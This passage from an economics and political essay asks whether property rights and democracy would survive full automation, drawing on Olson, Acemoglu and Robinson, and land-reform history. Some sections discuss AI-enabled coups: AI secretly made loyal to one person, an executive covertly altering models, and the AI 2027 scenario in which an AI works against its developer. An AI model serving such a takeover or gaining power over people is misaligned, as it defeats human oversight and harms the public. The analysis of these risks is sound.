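| $4,000 to $6,000 | 100 years |

No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income per person was $6,055, or roughly $18,000 in today's money. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that 32 democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that level without collapsing. That record does not rule out a small risk. If the true chance of collapse were 0.4 percent a year, a run of 736 years without one would happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, a democracy would have about an 18 percent chance of collapsing within 50 years.

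Later events have weakened that record. In 2020, V-Dem, a research institute that rates the world's governments, reported that Hungary was no longer a democracy, although it was far richer than Argentina had been. An elected government had weakened the courts, the press and the opposition by passing laws, without a coup. *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, found that wealth makes a democracy less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but does not help it recover once the slide has begun. Only about one in five democracies that started to slide avoided a breakdown.

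Whether the pattern would continue after full automation depends on what causes it. In *Democracy as an Equilibrium* (2005), Przeworski suggests that people in rich countries have too much to lose from a fight over power and too little to gain from winning it. Someone who already lives in luxury gains little from another million dollars but could lose everything in a failed coup. Abundance would strengthen this reason, at least for owners who mainly want to live well. It would not apply to people who always want more wealth, and Trammell and Patel expect those people to end up with most of it.

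Acemoglu and Robinson offer other explanations. Rich economies may have milder recessions, which would leave fewer moments when elites have little to lose from a coup. They are also more urban, and the poor can organize more easily in cities. An automated economy might well be stable, but living close together would help people less if they could no longer strike or win a confrontation with the police.

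All the rich democracies in these studies depended on workers, often highly skilled ones. Their survival is good evidence about the early years of the transition, when most people would still have jobs and democratic habits would be intact. It is much weaker evidence about an economy that had not needed workers for a generation.

### What could replace the power to strike?

Trammell and Patel accept that workers would lose the power that comes from being needed, but they think people could still have power because a group that can do enough damage has to be taken seriously even if it produces nothing. Technology may spread that ability widely, for example by making dangerous viruses easier to engineer. They think a society could deliberately design a milder form of such power, enough to give people a say over laws and resources, but they do not want people to use threats to extort the world.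 They compare this with going to the gym, which people took up when their jobs no longer kept them fit. Goldstein and Salib similarly suggest that cheap, powerful weapons could give future leaders more reason to fear citizens than leaders have now.

One advantage of this reply is that it does not depend on who owns the machines. But weapons are a poor substitute for strikes. Strikers can stop work for a day, negotiate and go back, and the harm grows slowly enough for both sides to reach a deal, whereas nobody can recall a virus after releasing it. A person who threatens to release one may also be threatening their own family, so others may not believe the threat. And a government that thought any citizen might cause a catastrophe would have a strong excuse to watch everyone. Kill switches on citizens' own machines would be much closer to a strike, but people would need to get them while they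 still had the power to demand them.

Trammell and Ho question whether people need this kind of power, given the support that pensioners and disabled people already receive. They think such payments can last without a threat from the recipients. If one rich citizen stops paying taxes, courts funded by everyone else's taxes force him to pay. The others keep paying because the same courts would punish them too if they stopped. In principle, this arrangement could continue forever.

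The comparison is strongest for people with lifelong disabilities who have never worked, a group most taxpayers don't expect to join. The public support they receive shows that voters will pay to help others out of sympathy or a sense of fairness. But they are a small minority, and many have relatives who work and vote. After full automation, nearly everyone would receive support and relatively few people would pay for it.

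Concentrated ownership would also weaken taxpayers' ability to enforce taxes on each other. When 100 million people pay taxes, the state can easily force one who refuses. But suppose ten owners provide all the revenue and six of them agree to stop paying. The state loses 60 percent of its income, and the other four may prefer joining the six to paying for a fight against them. The state could still win without the other taxpayers' support if it had its own armed forces and enough reserves to keep them running.

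The same problem affects Goldstein and Salib's claim that a state taxing private AI would still depend on its citizens. The state would depend on the citizens who owned the AI, so it would have to listen to most people if most people owned some. But if a few families owned nearly all of it, the state would have to listen to them, and their interests would often be opposed to everyone else's.

If ownership is that concentrated, the best reply is Goldstein and Salib's argument that leaders who need a majority would side with the voters against a few owners. This argument relies on votes rather than anyone's economic usefulness, but it assumes that losing an election still removes a leader from power. Today that is partly because soldiers, officials and workers would refuse to obey someone who ignored the result. If machines did their jobs, the outcome would depend on whose orders the machines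 followed. A majority could still overrule the owners if courts and elected bodies controlled the armed machines and no single person could redirect them. If one leader or the company that made the machines controlled them instead, the votes might have no effect.

A country could also use tax policy to keep ownership from becoming so concentrated. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this can help protect democracy, whatever its effect on poverty. When assets are more equal, voters want lower taxes, so the rich gain less from a coup. Costa Rica reformed its schools and land ownership after 1948, and its democracy lasted.

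The danger of a coup is greatest after such a reform is announced and before it is completed, when the rich know what they are about to lose and still have the means to prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973, where the prospect of radical land reform helped bring on a coup. A country that wanted to give every citizen a share of the machines would therefore do better to start while a coup still needs the cooperation of millions of workers.

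## If the order broke, would the new rulers respect existing property?

A coup changes who commands the police and whose orders the courts and share registries follow. The new rulers would take over the existing system of property titles and could cancel any of them. Whether they did would depend on who they were and what they still needed from the old owners. Some people who are hurrying to get rich before transformative AI arrives assume that their shares would survive a coup, while others expect the shares to become worthless immediately, but a coup alone would guarantee neither outcome.

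### Who would be in charge?

Plotters would need fewer allies if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone might also secretly build AI systems that are loyal to one person but trusted by the rest of the government, or that a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. Political leaders, military officers and the heads of AI companies are best placed to do any of this.

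A head of government who stayed in office illegally would already control the army and the tax office, so he could tax most fortunes without seizing them. The AI companies would be an exception, because whoever ran them might be able to overthrow him.

The leaders of an AI company would start out controlling the AI but with no legal claim to rule. They would probably violate their shareholders' property rights before they took over anything else, because the shareholders elect a board that can dismiss them. According to *On Owning Galaxies*, a chief executive whose AI obeyed him personally would be unlikely to step down just because the board pointed out its rights. Shareholders might still receive dividends, but only as long as he chose to pay them.

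A committee of officials and executives would have to divide power among its members, so it would need rules about who gets what. Existing property titles could be one of those rules. This is the main reason to think that fortunes might survive a break in the political order.

### Owners without an army

The blogger Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, gives the bleakest forecast for owners. He pictures an automated society as a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the base do all the work. The state at the top enforces property rights and can therefore redefine them. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders who don't work, fight or govern. Aristocrats once served as army officers, but machines would do that job too.

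These owners are safe until the state wants something they have. Borretti's example is a war in which the government needs their factories and aircraft. The owners sue, and the government, fighting for its survival, arrests them and takes the assets. He expects nobody to stop it, because the state would not have allowed companies to own autonomous weapons and the unemployed public would not want to defend billionaires. By the next day, the AI that runs a missile manufacturer is building missiles again under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

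Borretti says the main source of the disagreement is his belief that the rich have little political power. That belief is more plausible after a break in the political order than before one, because a break would remove the institutions through which wealth buys influence. California in 2026 seems to be a counterexample, since billionaires helped defeat a wealth tax and won a ban on others, but their money worked by funding an election campaign. Lawyers and lobbyists, too, are useful only where judges and legislators make the decisions.

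A wartime seizure can also happen without a break in the political order, and then the owners may get their property back. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize them. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. This is a mild test of Borretti's argument, because the war did not threaten the survival of the United States. But the steel companies had no army either, and they got their mills back because the president obeyed a court. Owners could not count on that after a break.

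The usual economic objection to Borretti is that countries that respect property grow richer than those that seize it. He agrees this is true today, because people create the wealth, and they stop trying if they expect the state to take what they make. But he argues that obedient AI systems would work just as hard for a new owner. He compares them to bees, which go back to work after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

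### How much would a selfish ruler take?

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) offers a way to make this argument precise. Olson, an economist, had read about a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily, yet most of them seemed to prefer him to the roving bandits he drove away. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because he will not be back, so people have no reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" expects to stay, so he takes only part, because people who can keep something will produce more for him to tax. Purely out of greed, he also protects them from other thieves.

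Suppose people produce 100 with no tax and 100(1 − *t*) at a tax rate of *t*. The ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). At a rate of 20 percent he gets 16, at 50 percent he gets 25, and at 80 percent he gets 16 again, because output has fallen to 20. A selfish ruler therefore stops at 50 percent. But if output stays at 100 whatever the tax rate, he collects 100*t* and does best by taking everything.

Most real cases would fall in between. Let *a* be the share of output that would disappear if the ruler took everything, so that output at a rate of *t* is 100(1 − *at*). Revenue then peaks at a rate of 1/(2*a*), capped at 100 percent.

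| Output lost if the ruler takes everything | Ruler's best tax rate | Output at that rate | Ruler gets | Everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 67% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 100% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

So owners can lose everything even if automation is incomplete. In this version, that happens once seizing everything would destroy half of output or less. The exact threshold depends on assuming that output falls in a straight line as the tax rises, and a different curve would change it.

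Olson's argument also depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who collects $10 million a year in tax from a factory worth $100 million gains by seizing it if he expects to be gone within ten years. Subjects therefore had good reason to want their king to live long. Machines that could put down any revolt would let rulers expect to last much longer. That would make property safer under Olson's assumptions, but it might not in an automated economy. A patient ruler held back from seizing property because he wanted his subjects to keep producing. If a seized robot factory produces as much as before, even a ruler who expects to last forever gains by taking it.

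The same reasoning changes what a ruler would spend on his subjects. In Olson's model, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income pays for public goods until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to that income. A ruler who received all of the increase would keep spending until the last dollar added only one, so he would invest more. But he would invest in whatever raised output, so he would build power stations and chip factories rather than schools or clinics for people who no longer worked.

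Olson's model also bears on whether owners would be safer in a democracy. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with market earnings takes less than a dictator would. If the dictator's best tax rate is one third, collecting one more dollar at that rate shrinks the economy by three dollars, which costs him a dollar of other revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of national income would also lose a dollar of its own earnings, so it stops at a lower rate. After full automation, a majority without assets would prefer the same rate as the dictator, like the voter who does not work in Meltzer and Richard's model. Owners would then have to rely on courts and constitutions to restrain the majority, though the public would still care a great deal whether a dictator or a majority collected the money.

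All of this assumes that rulers want revenue. Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power instead. Such a ruler might seize a fortune, even if output fell, because its owner could fund an opposition. He might also let loyal people keep their fortunes. In 2003, Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had financed opposition parties, and a state oil company later acquired the main part of his business. Other Russian billionaires who stayed out of politics kept their businesses, but their titles, though valid, depend on the ruler's goodwill.

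### What would still restrain the ruler?

In Olson's model, owners are safe only if taking their property reduces output. Today it does so for several reasons, and automation would weaken some of them faster than others.

The first protection owners would lose is probably rulers' need for private **saving**. Rulers now need private savers to pay for new factories, but a ruler who owned the robots could reinvest their output himself. He could avoid central planning by letting AI-managed firms compete and collecting their profits, much like the arrangement Trammell and Patel mention in which the state owns all capital.

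The need for **innovation** might restrain a new ruler for longer. If a few hundred engineers could still improve AI faster than it could improve itself, he would need to keep them willing to work, but he could do that by paying them well. His dependence on the engineers would not protect shareholders who weren't among them.

**Foreign suppliers** could make seizure less profitable by refusing to sell advanced chips to a government that had taken their investors' property. Suppose a country's machines produce 100 a year with imported parts and 40 without them. A ruler who seized everything and lost the imports would get 40, while a 50 percent tax would bring in 50 if owners did not cut back, so he would do better to tax. Seizure would become the better choice if local factories learned to make enough parts to raise output without imports to 60. Even before then, he could take his own citizens'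 property and keep paying foreign investors.

Borretti also allows that an economy where people keep some productive niches might outperform one run by AI alone, though he has not seen a convincing case that this will happen. If it did, the people in those niches would have some bargaining power, but the ruler would still not need passive investors.

These restraints would be strongest early in the transition. A group that took power while it still depended on human engineers and foreign chip suppliers would have selfish reasons to reassure them. Ten years later, the same group might no longer have those reasons, even without another coup.

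### Would a ruling group keep property for its own sake?

Alexander thinks fortunes might survive because a chief executive would need allies from the existing elite to take over. In the comments under *On Owning Galaxies*, he explains what would stop an executive who acted alone. A company trains its AI to follow written rules. To change them in his own favour, the executive would have to get past the shareholders, the government and the researchers who train the AI. He would have to replace the researchers with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then spend months altering every important model without anyone reporting it. Alexander notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could not even stop earlier safety teams from leaving to found competitors. An executive would also risk prison when he could instead accept being a trillionaire.

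Other readers were not persuaded. One replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions, and that a trillion dollars is nothing next to ruling everything. A plotter might need to buy some allies, but far fewer than there are property owners. Another asked whether a whole company might turn the AI to its own advantage more easily than its chief executive could alone. This is a serious objection, because researchers who would expose a boss acting alone might keep quiet if they shared in the gains.

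As an example, Alexander points to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast in which an American company called OpenBrain leads the race to build AI smarter than people. In one of its two endings, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's AI may be working against it, and the White House sets up a joint committee to oversee the company. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the most advanced projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders agree in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

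The committee ends up with five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the rules the AI follows. Each can also read the others' conversations with it, so nobody can secretly use it against the rest. Money and shares survive in this ending. The stock market soars and some billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest rank below the few people who control the AI.

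The story shows how such an outcome could happen, but it is weak evidence that it would. Alexander helped write it, so it does not independently support his view. The committee also comes to power through a contract and a statute, and elections continue. It gives both presidential candidates equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise alert Congress, the courts and the public. A group that had abolished elections would have much less to fear from exposure. *AI 2027* also warns that a dictator could later use loyal AI systems to replace the allies who had helped him. Alexander's argument is mostly about the people a plotter would need to take power, and the plotter might not need them afterward.

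The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, makes old fortunes matter even more. According to a critic in *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026), the scenario's epilogue turns the pre-transition distribution of wealth into permanent property rights over resources in space. The critic would be grateful for that future overall, since most alternatives look worse, but does not accept this part as a default.

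New rulers might keep money, prices and contracts because they help to allocate scarce goods, and still cancel their opponents' claims to property. In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, one reader suggested that a group in control of the AI might divide the proceeds according to existing shareholdings, since these offer a ready-made rule that looks fair. Another replied that plotters would more naturally split everything equally among themselves.

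Simple arithmetic supports the second reader's view. Suppose five people take control of an AI company and together own 10 percent of its shares. If they honour every share, 90 percent of the value goes to outsiders. A plotter who owns 4 percent would get 20 percent from an equal split among the five, five times as much. The five could also count only their own shares and divide everything in proportion to them, which would give that plotter 40 percent.

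Members of the group might still want secure property to protect themselves from each other. In a committee of 15, any eight members could combine to take the property of the other seven, but each of the eight would then have to fear being on the losing side next time. Olson explains the English settlement of 1689 this way. No faction was strong enough to defeat all the others, so they agreed on a parliament that included them all, along with independent judges and a bill of rights. Property became unusually secure as a result.

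This is a good reason to expect a balanced committee to respect its own members' property, but a weaker reason to expect it to respect anyone else's. Olson thinks other groups in England later won the vote because the people who already had it profited from dealing with them and would have struggled to suppress them. Shareholders without a seat on the committee could offer no useful work, and machines could easily suppress them.

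Owners inside the regime would also be at risk. They would need a force to enforce their titles, keep order and guard the data centres, and if they did not control it themselves, whoever did could replace them. The senators of the western Roman Empire, many of whom had turned free farmers into dependent tenants, relied on armies that other men commanded, and by the eighth century they were no longer the ruling class there. A shareholding elite that relied on a security service or AI systems controlled by somebody else would be in a similar position. Alexander could reply that some of the largest shareholders would be among the people giving the orders. But then their position in the regime would protect them, and an equally rich shareholder without such a position would not be safe.

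New rulers would probably not treat all property alike. A family's house threatens nobody, and taking millions of houses would create enemies for little gain. A rival AI company might allow its owners to overthrow the regime, so a cautious ruler would shut it down or take it over, even if he respected all other property. He might also target large private fortunes while his regime was still insecure, because their owners could finance a challenge. The assets that people buy to avoid poverty after automation are therefore among the most likely to be seized.

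### Why might they share?

Rulers who took the AI companies might share the proceeds with everyone else to buy support. In the first months after a coup, soldiers could still change sides, foreign governments would be deciding whether to recognise the regime, and crowds might fill the streets. Announcing a basic income would be a cheap way to calm people down. But rulers buying support would pay most to those who could hurt them, and the payments might stop once the threat had passed, as they do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

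Some rulers might share their wealth out of conviction, and not all of them would have to agree. Suppose 15 committee members each control an equal part of the economy, and three of them give away a tenth of what they have. People outside the committee would together receive 2 percent of total output, which in an economy 100 times the size of today's would be twice the world's total income now. This works only if each member can spend their share without the others' permission, so secure property within the ruling group could help people who have none. But people who seize power may be less generous than average, and their heirs might not share their beliefs.

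Sharing could also cost the rulers almost nothing. A basic income of $20,000 a year for eight billion people would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the world produces today. In an economy a thousand times larger, it would take about 0.15 percent of output, a loss that rulers who already had every luxury would hardly notice.

Olson gives a reason for caution, which is that dictators have wanted armies, prestige and territory, and these have cost more than their palaces. No amount of output completely satisfies those wants. A ruler competing with a rival might be unwilling to give away even a little. If two economies doubled every year by reinvesting everything, and one began giving away 1 percent of its output, it would be about 10 percent smaller than the other after 20 years. A ruler who expected a war might not accept that loss, though one at peace easily could.

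None of these motives would help former shareholders much. A ruler buying support would pay them only if they were still dangerous. One acting from conviction might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed on the day of the coup. A ruler who shared wealth only because it was cheap would pay a basic income and cancel the shares, because only the basic income would become cheaper relative to output as the economy grew. If shares in AI companies carried a right to 90 percent of output, honouring them would cost the ruler 90 percent of output however large the economy became.

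## What happened to property and redistribution in past revolutions and coups?

History offers a partial check on these guesses about rulers' motives. Communist revolutions expropriated owners, but many coups left most owners in place. Dictators have also redistributed more land than elected governments have. Many people in the debate over AI assume that a break in the political order destroys property, which is only sometimes true, and that only a democracy will redistribute, which is wrong about land.

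### Shareholders and bondholders

After seizing power in November 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalized Russia's banks within two months, cancelled the tsarist government's debts in February 1918 and took over large-scale industry that June. China's Communists closed the Shanghai stock exchange in 1949. In a chapter of Chambers and Dimson's *Financial Market History* (2016), Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton record a total loss on both countries' stocks and bonds. Russia had about 6 percent of the world's stock market value in 1900, so an investor who held every market in proportion to its size would have had about 6 percent of their investment at risk there, while a Russian who had invested only at home could have lost everything.

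Some foreign bondholders eventually got a little back. Dimson and his colleagues noted in their 2013 yearbook that the Russian and Chinese governments paid compensation to some countries in the 1980s and 1990s, but still put the loss at 99 percent of present value. Delay alone explains most of that loss. At an interest rate of 6 percent, $100 repaid after 70 years has a present value of about $1.70.

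Bryan Taylor, chief economist at the data company Finaeon, thinks "total loss" is too strong for China. Many Shanghai owners, both Chinese and British, had moved their companies to Hong Kong. The 41 rubber companies listed in Shanghai in 1929 had all their plantations in Malaya and Java, where the Communists could not seize them. Much of the damage also came before the revolution. The value of company shares listed in Shanghai fell from $272 million in 1920 to $86 million in 1940, after the Depression and the Japanese invasion, and the exchange's total value fell to $50 million after the war. The owners who did best held assets beyond the new rulers' reach. Holding assets abroad would be little help if someone's AI gave him power over the whole world.

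In Eastern Europe, war and Communist rule ended share trading for decades. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* dates the closures to 1939 in Poland, 1947 in Romania and 1948 in Hungary. The new governments did not compensate investors, according to Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets*. After Communism fell, some old claims regained value because later governments chose to recognize them, more than 40 years after the seizures. In 1991 Czechoslovakia began returning buildings and farmland to people who had lost them after February 1948, or to their heirs, and Hungary gave people vouchers worth part of what they had lost.

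Such losses were the exception among the larger markets. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton follow 23 countries that held nearly all of the world's stock market value in 1900. All 23 markets closed at some point, usually during a war, but in 21 of them the researchers could trace what shares were worth before and after the closure. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, by the same researchers, gives the same count. The 21 include Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria, which all had dictatorships, and several countries that Germany occupied.

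Investors could lose nearly everything even when the market survived. Japanese shares lost 98 percent of their value between 1945 and 1949, according to Bloomberg's *Blame WWII, But Emerging Markets Have Underperformed Since 1900*. Japan had no Communist revolution, but it had lost a war, inflation was very high, and the American occupation was breaking up the family conglomerates that dominated its industry.

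A market index also cannot show whose shares the state took. The Nazi government forced Jewish owners to sell their businesses for a fraction of what they were worth, and the businesses carried on under new owners. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen had helped finance Hitler's rise, but he lost his fortune after he opposed the war in 1939 and fled. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue that nobody's property is secure once a state can strip some people of their rights at will. They would therefore treat Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940 as total losses, like Russia and China. This overstates what the average shareholder lost, since many German and French investors still had their shares after the war, but it describes the risk to an individual owner better than the index does.

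*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999), the widest survey, covers 39 markets from 1921 to 1996. American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the fastest of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8 percent. At those rates, a dollar would have grown to about $23.50 in America and $1.80 in the median country, excluding dividends. Americans who expect shares to survive any upheaval may be generalizing from the luckiest country in the survey.

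Jorion and Goetzmann had to guess how much investors lost when a market disappeared. They assumed 50 percent in their 1997 draft and 75 percent in the published version, while Białkowski and Ronn say it should be 100 percent. Falling prices were only a weak sign that a market would disappear. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of the draft, reports that prices fell by 27 percent in the year before closure in markets that vanished, compared with 16 percent in markets that later recovered.

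### Land reform under dictators

Farmland was the main form of wealth in most countries until the twentieth century, and governments have often taken it from large owners and given it to peasants. The political scientist Michael Albertus has collected the most data on these land reforms. He estimates that Latin American governments took and redistributed 128 million hectares, slightly more than the area of South Africa, between 1930 and 2008 (cited in Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022, *On the Political Economy of Land Reform*).

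If inequality led voters to redistribute, as the median-voter model predicts, Latin American democracies should have taken more land than the region's dictatorships. An early paper, Albertus's *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, compares 19 countries from 1951 to 1990 and finds the opposite:

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Years of government observed | 359 | 401 |
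| Average share of farmland expropriated each year | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Estimated chance of an extreme redistribution within five years | 6% | 24% |

An "extreme" redistribution takes at least 3 percent of a country's farmland in one year. If the five-year chances stayed constant for 20 years, a landowner would have a 22 percent chance of living through one in a democracy and a 67 percent chance in an autocracy. Albertus also compared each country with itself, which controls for lasting differences such as geography. Dictators redistributed significantly more than elected governments did in Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru, and elected governments did not redistribute significantly more than dictators in any country.

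The pattern also holds outside Latin America, where Albertus (2015), in *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, counts 54 episodes of land redistribution in 45 countries since 1900. More than 80 percent occurred where rulers were not allied with landowners and faced few institutions that could block them. The exceptions were mostly minor reforms.

Both conditions matter, because a ruler who depends on landowners won't want to dispossess them, and one who faces independent courts, a legislature and a hostile bureaucracy may be unable to. In *A Theory of Land Reform*, another chapter of the same book, Albertus argues that rulers have two motives. A ruler takes the estates to destroy rivals who could finance a coup and to reassure his allies that he won't abandon them for the old elite. He then gives the land to peasants to buy off people who might revolt.

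Taiwan's land reform shows how much a ruler's allies matter to redistribution. China's Nationalist Party did little to redistribute land while it governed the mainland, where many of its supporters were landlords. After losing the civil war, it fled to Taiwan, where it didn't depend on the local landlords for support. In 1953 it made them sell most of their rented land to the tenants, and it paid the landlords in bonds and shares of state companies.

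In Peru, General Juan Velasco seized power in 1968 and broke up the great estates. The government paid the owners largely in bonds, which inflation later made almost worthless. The data are sparse, but Peru's Gini coefficient fell from 0.55 in the early 1970s to 0.49 in the early 1980s, which still left the country very unequal.

Dictators do not always take from the rich to give to the poor. *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform*, by Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, models a ruler who divides confiscated land between elite supporters, to strengthen their loyalty, and farmers, to weaken their opposition. In the model, the more unequal landownership is at the start, the more likely the reform is to increase that inequality.

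People who receive land from a dictator may not fully own it either. In *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps in Latin America*, Albertus (2020) studies governments that hand out land without secure titles, using data from 1920 to 2010. Autocracies whose rulers were not allied with landowners created most of these gaps in property rights, and democracies typically closed them. In Mexico, the ruling party kept peasants dependent on the state for credit and for permission to use their land, so voting against the party was riskier for them than it would have been for full owners.

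These findings cover only land, and democracies more often redistribute through taxes and benefits, as Acemoglu and colleagues' results on tax revenue suggest. Land is also unusually easy to seize because it can't be moved, although data centres and robot factories would also be hard to move in the short run. The owners of AI companies, like large landowners, could threaten a ruler, so the history of land reform suggests that a ruler who took power without their help would seize their companies. It also suggests that if the heads of AI companies led the coup themselves, they would leave their own property alone.

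### Coups that protected owners

Military coups ended the two largest land reforms by Latin American democracies, in Guatemala under Jacobo Árbenz and in Chile under Eduardo Frei and Salvador Allende. The elected governments had taken the land under their own laws, and the governments that replaced them gave much of it back to its former owners.

In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende in September 1973. His government suppressed the unions and returned many of the companies that Allende's officials had taken over. Białkowski and Ronn contrast Pinochet's Chile with Russia in 1917. An investor in Chile who stayed out of opposition politics could expect to trade shares in reasonable safety, while obedience would not have protected a shareholder in revolutionary Russia.

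Pinochet's military government favoured private property in almost every industry, but it kept Chile's most valuable asset, the big copper mines, under state ownership. Chile had nationalized the mines in 1971, and his government agreed to compensate the American companies that had owned them but did not give them back. A law reserved a tenth of the state copper company's export sales for the armed forces, which used the money to buy weapons. Shareholders in the leading AI companies might likewise fare worse than other owners, even under a ruler who was friendly to business.

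### Young regimes and old ones

The danger to owners also depends on how long a regime has lasted. Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Mancur Olson tested this in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). They built on Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason to protect producers. They compared autocracies by how long the current ruler had been in power, and democracies by how long the democratic system had lasted.

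One of the paper's measures of security was the ratings that consultants sell to foreign investors. Another was the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than as cash. If people hold $30 of every $100 in notes and coins, the share is 0.7. The share tends to be low where people don't trust banks to honour deposits or courts to enforce contracts.

Property and contracts were more secure the longer an autocrat had ruled or a democracy had lasted, and they were most secure in long-lasting democracies. A young democracy, however, could offer owners less protection than a dictator who had been in power for decades. An autocrat's death or overthrow could end the security he had provided, while an old democracy's protections did not depend on any one leader.

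This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, because rulers who protect property might stay in power longer. However, Albertus found in his doctoral thesis, *Political regimes and redistribution* (2011), that dictators who expropriated tended to last longer than those who did not. The two results are compatible if a new ruler takes his rivals' property early and afterwards protects the people who are left. Owners would then be in most danger in the first few years after a new ruler takes power, and the owners who remained would mostly be people the ruler found useful or harmless.

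### Do only catastrophes reduce inequality?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel surveys inequality from the Stone Age to the present and concludes that large reductions have almost always followed one of four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilized whole populations, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. In Japan, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century, and the resulting shortage of workers roughly doubled the real wages of English labourers over the next hundred years.

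If Scheidel is right, a peaceful democracy is unlikely to undo extreme inequality after automation. But the economist Daniel Waldenström raises a serious objection in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), where he argues that war and confiscation explain only a small part of the twentieth century's fall in wealth inequality. He attributes most of the fall to ordinary families buying homes and saving for pensions. Wealth in Sweden became much more equal even though the country stayed out of both world wars. Scheidel replies that the threat of war changed Swedish politics too. That is plausible for the 1940s, but it doesn't explain the later decades of saving well.

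For an economy without workers, why inequality fell in the past matters more than who is right in this dispute. Plague raised wages because employers needed the survivors. Governments at war taxed the rich heavily partly because they were asking millions of ordinary men to fight. Neither cause would work in the same way if machines did the farming and the fighting. The peaceful process Waldenström describes would fail too, since families bought their homes and built up their pensions out of wages. That leaves revolution and state collapse from Scheidel's list, and taxation or public ownership among the peaceful methods.

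### How China's old elite recovered

An old elite may recover even from a revolution that destroys its fortunes. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and four colleagues studied China using archival records from the land reform period, modern censuses and household surveys. The Communists took the landlords' land in the early 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they closed schools and universities and persecuted people from "bad" class backgrounds. In the short run, these measures left the next generation of elite families with little advantage.

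The grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite regained an advantage, earning 16 percent more than others and having 11 percent more years of schooling. They had inherited almost no wealth, so Alesina and colleagues looked for other things that families could pass on. These grandchildren were more likely to believe that hard work leads to success, and they viewed markets and education more favourably. Networks of relatives had also survived the revolution.

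A 16 percent advantage is tiny compared with the gap between a landlord and his tenants in 1940, so this was a recovery of status more than of wealth. The recovery also depended on the market reforms China began in 1978, after which a good education and long hours could earn a person more.

Transformative AI would close most of this route. A dispossessed family could still teach its children mathematics and discipline, but nobody would pay them for either. Thrift would help only those with something to save. Personal connections might keep or even gain value if officials decided who received machines or larger payments. The grandchildren of people who lost everything in a break would then have to rely on the favour of those in power, who would probably show little to families that had been enemies of the regime.

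### Rulers who needed people

Every ruler in these studies needed human workers and soldiers. The Communists in Russia and China gave peasants land, but let them keep it only as long as the rulers found it useful. In 1917 the Bolsheviks let peasants divide up the landlords' estates, which helped the Bolsheviks win the civil war with an army made up mostly of peasants. From 1929, when their rule was secure, they forced the peasants into collective farms. China's Communists gave peasants land in the early 1950s and had taken most of it into collectives by the end of 1956.

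The need for workers also limited what rulers could take. By 1921, large-scale Russian industry was producing about a fifth of what it had before the First World War, and peasants had cut back their planting because the state seized their grain. Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and allowed private trade and small private businesses, which lasted until the late 1920s. A regime whose robots kept producing would not have had to make these concessions.

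In Albertus's theory, rulers redistribute both to destroy rivals and to buy off the poor. Automation would weaken the second motive but not the first, so the historical record is a better guide to whether a new ruler would seize the AI companies than to whether he would share them with the public.

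## Would AI systems uphold human property?

Everyone who seized property in those revolutions and coups was human. AI systems could gain power of their own without a coup, by earning money, running companies and coming to own much of the economy while elections and courts continued as before. People would then keep their houses and shares only as long as the AIs accepted this.

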